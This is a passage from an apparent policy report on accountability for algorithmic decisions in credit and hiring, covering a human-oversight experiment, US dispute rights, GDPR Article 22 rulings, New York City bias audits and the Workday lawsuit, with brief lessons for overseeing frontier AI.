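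The team then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices each between pairs of applicants. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. The team randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The team told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

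The warning made little difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the advice.

The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favor women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences mattered about as much with AI as without it.

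EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarized the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. No group let the AI decide by itself, so the experiment does not directly compare human review with full automation. Participants followed the generic AI only loosely, so their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's own would have been, though human review may not have removed the bias.

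Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed earlier research and reached a more negative conclusion. Policies expect human reviewers to correct an algorithm's errors and biases and to make exceptions where its rules are too rigid, but Green finds that most of the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. He adds that requiring human review can do harm, because it makes officials feel safe adopting a poor system and reduces the pressure on those who sold or approved it. For instance, an agency could blame a wrong decision on the employee who signed it.

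### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Experiments like these can show how a change in information or advice alters people's choices, but they show much less about how firms respond. A bank that has to give reasons might choose a simpler model or drop a factor it would be embarrassed to name, and a study of borrowers would miss both changes. These experiments also don't measure what a regulator learns from enforcing such a rule, and nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is a catastrophe.

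The professionals in the European experiment judged applicants on six ordinary facts, in their own line of work. Those with the generic AI knew it was biased but still let some of its bias through. It would therefore be unwise to assume that human oversight works when an engineer has to approve the actions of a frontier model, whose reasoning is much harder to inspect and whose worst failures nobody has seen before.

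Defenders of oversight can reply that the engineer would have better training, more time and more authority. The professionals in the experiment made their choices online for about €4 to €6 and never learned whether they had chosen well. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they lacked this feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A safety team that spends weeks testing one model and can block its release is in a much stronger position than someone choosing between pairs of applicants on a screen.

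This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a forecast, but the advantages may be smaller than they look. Training works best with feedback. A loan officer can find out which borrowers defaulted, but a safety team has no past catastrophes to learn from. Extra time helps before a model is released, but not once the model is taking thousands of actions an hour. Authority may not be enough either, since the professionals said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. A developer could test its reviewers by planting known faults in a model's work and counting how many they find. A high score would be evidence for the reply, but only for the kinds of fault the developer had thought to plant.

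## The record of explanation and dispute rights in credit and employment

Experiments can test whether borrowers use the reasons in a refusal letter, but they can't show how thousands of lenders respond once the law requires such letters. American credit has the longest record of how lenders respond. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which lets people dispute errors in their credit files. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the mid-1970s. Job applicants in the United States have much weaker rights. The European Union has applied one rule to automated decisions in lending, hiring and most other fields since 2018.

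### Two laws behind one letter

A letter refusing a car loan usually has to satisfy two laws. One of them, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bans discrimination in lending and entitles the applicant to reasons for the refusal. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender must also state its decision in writing, give its name and address, state the ban on discrimination, and name the federal agency that enforces the Act against that lender. The lender may leave out the reasons at first if it tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to supply them.

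If the lender used a credit report, the FCRA requires the notice to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, as the FTC explained in testimony to the Senate. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal. If an unpaid debt in the report led to the refusal, the CFPB requires the lender to say so, and a statement that it consulted a credit report is not enough. Listing the key factors behind her credit score is not enough either, because they explain the score and not the lender's own decision. The lender also can't just say that she missed its pass mark or didn't meet its internal policies, according to the rule's text on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff.

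Lenders have more freedom in choosing the principal reasons. In the earlier example, the bank compared the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, and she fell 20 points short on length of residence and 12 short on debts. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants. If that average were 12 points higher than the first group's for debts and the same for residence, she would be 24 points short on debts and still 20 short on residence. Debts would move to the top of her letter, although nothing about her or the software had changed.

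If a lender uses both a credit score and a loan officer's judgment, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score is borderline and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender must also disclose any single fact that triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy. It can't leave out a principal reason because that reason looks odd, so a refusal letter may list the age of the applicant's car.

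### Guidance on AI lending in 2026

These rules predate modern machine learning, and the CFPB issued two circulars on how they apply to it. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, it held lenders responsible for the notices even if another company supplied the model. The second, from 2023, dealt with the CFPB's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. Compliance Alliance quotes the CFPB as saying the checklist satisfies the law only if the reasons ticked are specific and were the principal ones. A lender whose model penalized unusual spending, for example, couldn't tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest match.

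The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. NCLC (2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it would keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, and that it had no pressing need for the rest because it was cutting back enforcement. It raised no specific objection to either circular and said some guidance might return. But Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn as of its April 2, 2026 update.

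The CFPB's 2026 changes to its credit rules concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programs, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that uses AI must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons when it denies credit. It has less official help in determining those reasons, and is less likely to face a federal investigation if it gets them wrong. Private lawsuits remain possible, and NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

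### How a dispute reaches the lender

Correcting the data behind a decision involves several companies. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, describes the process in detail. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

If the applicant's file contains a default that belongs to someone else, she can dispute it by mail, by phone or on Equifax's website. The website offers her a short menu of descriptions, which match less than a quarter of the codes that Equifax uses internally. Equifax then sends the lender that reported the default one or two numeric codes, any documents she supplied and sometimes a few words of description. It sends these through e-OSCAR, a system it owns jointly with three other companies. The lender replies with a two-digit code for keeping, changing or deleting the entry. In the vast majority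 of disputes, Equifax makes the lender's choice final without any review, even if her documents contradict it.

In effect, the lender decides whether it made a mistake. Disputing the item again may not help the consumer. Under its policy, Equifax presumes that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days is frivolous unless it contains new information. According to the CFPB, Equifax had no effective way to tell when people were repeating a dispute due to its own failure to fix the error the first time.

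Part of the explanation is volume, since Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. TransUnion, another national bureau, had 171 workers in 2021 to respond to disputes covering 38 million items, according to ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 items per worker, or roughly half a minute per item in a 2,000-hour working year. At that speed, a person seldom weighs the evidence in a dispute. TransUnion has since added staff but would not say how many.

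### How often disputes correct errors

The best-known measure of errors in credit reports is old, but it comes from a sample of the public rather than of people who had complained. For its 2012 study, the FTC had 1,001 people check 2,968 of their credit reports with a researcher's help. One in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. Four out of five people who filed disputes got some change to their reports.

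Most corrections had little effect. Slightly more than one person in ten saw their credit score change, and about one in twenty saw it change by more than 25 points. But the FTC found that 5% of consumers, or about 10 million of the 200 million people with credit files, had errors that could make a car loan or insurance more expensive.

The researchers' help probably raised the success rate, because people working alone may miss a mistake or describe it badly. The FTC later surveyed 121 participants who had not received a correction they accepted. Of these, 37 now agreed that the disputed information was right, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to stop disputing it. Some of them may have been mistaken, but a fall in the number of disputes would not show that the errors were gone.

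The newest figures are for complaints to the government, which come from a much less representative group. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) records 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million were about credit reports and similar files. Companies closed 40% of the complaints they received by providing non-monetary relief, such as a correction, and 51% by providing only an explanation.

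Errors are unlikely to have become 19 times as common in six years. The CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, and to social media influencers and AI agents. One person can also complain about several companies in a single session. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how common errors are or how often people with genuine errors succeed.

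Credit bureaus and consumers disagree about who has already filed a dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people complaining of incorrect information or a bad investigation said they had first tried to fix the problem with the bureau. In 2024 and early 2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%. Experian, the third national bureau, reported prior disputes at least as often as consumers did. These companies do the same work, so gaps this large mean that at least some of the records must be unreliable.

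### What happened when enforcement weakened

In January 2025, days before a new administration took office, the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million and ordered it to reform its dispute process. The agency's new leadership then froze investigations and dropped other cases, including one against TransUnion. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling sharply in the summer of 2025 and was down by about half by October. Equifax, which must comply with its order for five years, showed no similar decline.

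The CFPB says its complaint data can't support such comparisons because the bureaus defined relief differently. It also reports that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That total is consistent with ProPublica's reporting, since Equifax and TransUnion could account for nearly all of it as the number of complaints grew.

TransUnion gave another explanation for its decline, saying that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to a different internal channel. Experian was still under some pressure because the CFPB was still suing it over its dispute handling. CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* describes that lawsuit as in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that a specific order protected consumers more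 than the general law or an unfinished lawsuit did.

### Hiring software that applicants never see

A refused borrower at least gets a letter from the lender. A rejected job applicant may get a form email or no reply, and American employers generally don't have to give reasons, except under newer state laws such as Colorado's. The applicant can't tell whether a recruiter read her application or software ranked it too low for anyone to open, so she has no reason to ask for a correction.

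Lawyers have therefore turned to the FCRA, which also covers background checks. An employer that buys a report on an applicant must first tell her and get her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights so that she can correct mistakes. The dispute is over whether a score from hiring software counts as such a report.

Regulators had already applied the law to new kinds of data. In 2012, the website Spokeo, which compiled profiles of people from online and offline sources, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed the profiles to recruiters without following the FCRA. In 2024, the CFPB issued a circular that applied the law to algorithmic hiring scores, according to a Built In article on the new lawsuit. The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with its circulars on AI lending.

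Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large employers, on January 20, 2026, in a case that now tests this theory. They allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human sees their applications. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Legal Reader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes plaintiff Eric Kistler as saying, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue."

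The outcome may depend on whether Eightfold fits the FCRA's definition, which covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers in order to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold does this by collecting data on applicants and selling scores to employers. A software company could answer that it only supplies a tool that employers use to sort their own applications. This answer is weaker if the company adds data from elsewhere, and the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold takes data from social media profiles. By April, the case had moved from a California state court to a federal one. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) treats the plaintiffs' theory as untested in its overview of the first half of 2026.

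A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants notice of the score and a way to correct the data behind it, but not the employer's reasons, because the part of American law that requires reasons covers only credit. The damages could still change how companies behave. A willful violation of the FCRA carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of loss, so a company that willfully violated the law when scoring a million people could owe at least $100 million.

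### Article 22 in the European courts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Other articles of the GDPR entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

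Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made by software alone, so a company can try to avoid it by saying that a person was involved. Courts have had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article. Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids this loophole by also covering some decisions that people make with AI advice.

In the first major case, a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in outline how it calculated scores, but it kept the weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would owe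 the applicant an explanation, and it couldn't give one because the agency held the necessary information.

In February 2025, the court explained what people can ask for, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's software rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it goes further than the American rule, under which a lender can give only "length of residence" as a reason. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides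 how much the person may see.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them from the UK, tested what counts as human involvement by suing in Amsterdam, where Uber's European company is based. A British union supported them. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some cases was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It also treated Ola's use of fraud scores and earnings profiles to assign rides as automated decision-making. Uber did not fully comply with the ruling, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated daily penalties.

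There seems to be no EU-wide count of how often people ask for human review or an explanation under these rules. Formal cases were rare in the early years. In 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, analyzed just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe. Most requests never lead to a ruling, so this figure can't be compared directly with Equifax's 765,000 disputes a month. Still, refusal letters tell American borrowers about their right to dispute, while Europeans may first have to work out that software made the decision.

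In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the change, companies could automate decisions about contracts even when a human could make them. National governments, which must approve the package together with the European Parliament, discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. A draft of the governments' first compromise dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The governments were working on a second compromise in April.

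### What made a right usable

The rules differ in who has to act, how soon, and what a violation can cost.

| Right | Who must act | Deadline | Possible cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a US credit refusal | The lender | 30 days after a complete application | The person's losses, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages |
| Investigation of disputed US credit data | The credit bureau and the lender that supplied the data | Usually 30 days | $100 to $1,000 per person if willful, or the actual loss, plus punitive damages |
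| Copy of a US hiring report | The employer | Before it rejects the applicant because of the report | The same as for disputed credit data |
| Explanation or human review under the GDPR | The company that makes the decision, which can be a credit agency | One month, or three in complex cases | A fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Notice seems to matter most, because the other features are useless to someone who doesn't know there is anything to contest. The FCRA's deadlines and damages didn't help people who didn't know a company had scored them. A named duty-holder matters most when several companies share the work, as in the SCHUFA case.

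Deadlines make companies respond to complaints but don't ensure that the responses are good. When people complain through the CFPB, each credit bureau has 60 days to respond, and in mid-2025 all three were taking more than 50 days on average. Some replies were identical or nearly identical to more than 1,000 others. Penalties give companies a reason to do more than reply, but only if someone enforces them. The Uber drivers had a union and a court that imposed daily penalties on the company, while Americans with errors in their credit reports have had less help from the CFPB since 2025.

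A law on frontier models could easily include three of these features by naming the developer as the duty-holder, setting a deadline for reporting incidents and fining developers that miss it. But most areas of regulation use deadlines and fines, so their presence in a frontier law would not show that the idea came from credit. Individual notice did the most for borrowers but is the hardest feature to reuse, because there is no particular person to notify before a catastrophe.

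### When one complaint exposes a wider fault

In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Because the dealer told Ramirez why it had refused, this fault came to light, and his lawsuit grew into a class action for 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files.

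The US Supreme Court limited the result in 2021, ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files, but it had not yet done them any concrete harm. This is a serious limit for safety regulation, because a regulator of catastrophic risk most needs to find faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

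Credit bureaus could find shared faults much sooner by comparing disputes. If hundreds of people contest entries from the same lender, the lender's records are probably wrong. Yet the CFPB found that Equifax, which received about nine million disputes a year, had no process for considering such patterns when it handled individual disputes. The CFPB's own complaint database was more useful. By 2015, the three national bureaus were the most complained-about companies in it. In 2022, the CFPB published a critical report on them and guidance on investigating disputes. Over the next few years, the share of complaints that ended in relief rose to about ten times its 2020 level.

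The database has since become a weaker warning system. The CFPB says it can't rely on the data to show what consumers experience, because of misuse and inconsistent definitions. In 2026, it added notices telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus first. That may reduce misuse, but it will also make patterns harder for outsiders to see, because the bureaus don't publish the results of their internal disputes.

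Some faults give the people affected no visible reason to complain. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live server that calculated credit scores. According to NCLC, the faulty code led to wrong scores for hundreds of thousands of people in March 2022. A borrower with one of those scores would have seen a plausible number, and every entry in her credit file could have been correct. Someone had to compare many scores or test the software to find the fault, and the rights to an explanation and a dispute don't require anyone to do either.

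## The record of disparate-impact rules and bias audits

Since 1971, American law has given rejected applicants a reason to compare how an employer's requirements affect different groups. New York City has required some employers to pay for such a comparison and publish it since 2023.

### From Griggs to a three-step test

When the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina stopped openly keeping Black workers in its lowest-paid department. But it required a high-school diploma, aptitude tests or both for the better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, an impact ratio of about 0.35. White employees hired without diplomas were doing the same work well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company, regardless of its intentions, because it had not shown that the requirements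 were related to the jobs.

Later rulings and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 developed this into a three-step test. Suppose an employer's software rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, and 60% of men but 42% of women pass.

1. The claimant identifies the practice and shows the disparity. Here the impact ratio is 0.7.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. It might have records showing that people with long gaps tend to quit early.
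3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. A short work sample might predict quitting equally well and pass 57% of women, which would raise the ratio to 0.95.

The credit rules used similar wording until July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a lender had to have a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet "as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

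Claimants seldom win disparate-impact cases. In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), the legal scholar Michael Selmi found that claimants in a sample of federal employment cases won about a quarter of the time in trial courts and about a fifth of the time on appeal. He also found that the theory had achieved little beyond challenges to written tests, and argued that it had encouraged judges to define intentional discrimination too narrowly.

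These figures show that the claims are hard to win, but they leave out cases that settled and employers who dropped a bad test before anyone sued, so the rule may still have changed how employers behave. One obstacle, which compulsory audits could remove, is that the employer holds the data a claimant needs for the first step.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer therefore needs an audit if it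 gives the software's score 51% of the weight, but not if it gives the score and an interview equal weight.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports the share of each group that the software selected or, if the software gives scores, the share that scored above the median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The auditor may leave out ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must state how many applicants' sex or race was unknown.

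An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a large disparity. Suppose software scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, and the employer could comply by publishing that figure. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. Applicants may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the employer doesn't have to change anything after a bad result. Lawmakers expected publicity to steer applicants away from unfair tools and push employers toward better ones.

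### How few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits during the law's first months. They found audits at 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants at 13 (3%).

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Some may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or kept one private because the results looked risky. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody can establish whether the employer complied. They could count only the employers that visibly complied, so they couldn't measure how many broke the law.

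Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain some of the gap in *Auditing Work*, for which they interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

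A longer search found more audits but led to the same conclusion. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had posted one. An industry survey found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Comparing these percentages overstates the shortfall, because much of this software only stores and sorts applications. But ten is still very few, given that these are the largest employers in the country and many of them hire in New York.

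### What the published audits contained

Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough for an audit to count towards the 53%. Both samples may look better than the whole market if employers with bad results were less likely to publish them.

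The law allows employers with too few records to use invented test data, and 16% of the reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated applicant scores and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Randomly generated scores don't depend on an applicant's sex, so an audit based on them gives applicants no information about the software.

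Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but auditors may pool records from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can then post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share results from the same analysis. Pooling gives an auditor a larger sample but hides what each employer did with the tool. One employer may interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, and the second could have a serious disparity that the pooled figures miss.

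Auditors calculated the impact ratio inconsistently. The ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. If professional auditors can't apply a one-line formula consistently, harder measurements will need much more detailed instructions.

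### Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 430 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.50 = 0.86, which is above 0.8. Suppose the software also selects 60 of 300 people whose sex is unrecorded. The auditor leaves these 300 people out of the calculation, but the true ratio depends on their sex.

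| Who the 300 people were | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 43.0% | 50.0% | 0.86 |
| All men | 43.0% | 43.1% | 1.00 |
| Half women, with the same selection rate as the men | 40.0% | 46.1% | 0.87 |
| All women | 37.7% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| The 60 selected were men and the 240 rejected were women | 34.7% | 52.8% | 0.66 |

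The published figure is close to the truth if the 300 people who didn't state their sex are evenly split between men and women. If the men and women among them were equally likely to be selected, about four-fifths of the 300 would have to be women before the ratio fell below 0.8. That may be unlikely, but an auditor can't rule it out, and women who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their sex.

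Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the impact ratios. For each group, they assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to that group, then calculated its ratio if the software had selected none of them and if it had selected all of them. In the example, this would put the ratio for women between 0.66 and 1.12. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption. Under the milder assumption that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could have been.

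Both percentages measure the share of reassuring results that depend on people the auditor couldn't classify. They don't estimate how many tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the selection rate of the people with missing data, as the table does with its 60 out of 300. If that rate is close to everyone else's, the missing data can change the result much less.

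The ratio of 0.86 passes the four-fifths rule, but it would be less reassuring than it looks even if no data were missing. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 times.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints from the public and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline and found that 75% of their test calls about hiring software never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer.

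The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither review covered employers that used the software and posted nothing, where serious violations seem most likely.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to search for them. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. DCI sells audits under this law and so gains from stricter enforcement, but the account is consistent with those of other firms. The department's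 reply is weak because the department relies on complaints to a hotline that loses them, so it would have little evidence even if violations were widespread.

Enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Even with better enforcement, the gap in the definition would still let an employer avoid an audit by giving the software's score a little less weight.

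The law therefore gives little support to the idea that a government learns to oversee AI by starting with ordinary decisions. New York created a market for auditors, some of whom may have gained useful skills. But after two years, the agency in charge was barely using the procedures it had written for investigating hiring software, and had seldom asked the city's technology office for help.

### The search for a fairer lending model

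Auditors of lending software have a harder measurement problem. Credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask car-loan applicants about their race or sex, although mortgage lenders must ask. A bank testing its car loans for disparities therefore has to estimate each applicant's race or sex, usually from names and addresses, and errors in those estimates can hide or exaggerate a real gap.

The best-documented outside review of a lending model began with a private dispute over Upstart, an online lender that considers facts such as education in addition to credit history. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.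 Upstart objected to the group's method but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

The monitor had access to Upstart's data and time to look for alternative models, which New York's auditors often lacked. In reports from 2021 to 2024, it described gaps in approval rates for Black applicants that were large enough to justify a search for a less discriminatory model. The search produced candidates, but the monitor and Upstart couldn't agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller gap.

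An example shows why that is difficult. Suppose a bank's model approves 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and 5.0% of the borrowers default. An alternative approves 480 men and 430 women, and 5.3% default. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to about 0.90. With about 900 loans under each model, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the default rate, so a civil rights lawyer could argue that the second model works "as well". The bank could answer that the difference, if real, means 300 more defaults per 100,000 loans. More data would show whether the difference is real, but not whether the smaller gap justifies the extra defaults.

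At the third step of the legal test, courts must make this judgment without a number to guide them. Upstart's monitorship shows that close technical review is possible when a company cooperates, but that it can end without a decision if nobody has the authority to set the standard.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of disparate-impact law against hiring software is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, which sells such software to more than 11,500 organizations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was not his employer. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go forward on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands part of the hiring decision to the vendor's software.

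In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs have since also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In June 2026, Lin let them keep their claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

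On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the proposed classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments, which concern the first step of the legal test. Workday says the lawsuit combines three different features, built by two companies, that each customer switches on and sets up for itself. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people. According to Workday, 112 of the employers involved had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants described the same rejections and silence from both groups of employers.

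If that is right, much of what the applicants blame on the software may have other causes. But their recollections are poor evidence for comparing the two groups of employers, since a rejection looks the same to an applicant whether it came from a person or a program. Selection rates by age would be better evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data it handed over contains no ages. The plaintiffs in this age discrimination case may therefore be unable to calculate an impact ratio by age, and Workday can use the missing data against them.

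Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. If she breaks up the group, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few would find that worthwhile over one job they didn't get.

### The federal government withdraws

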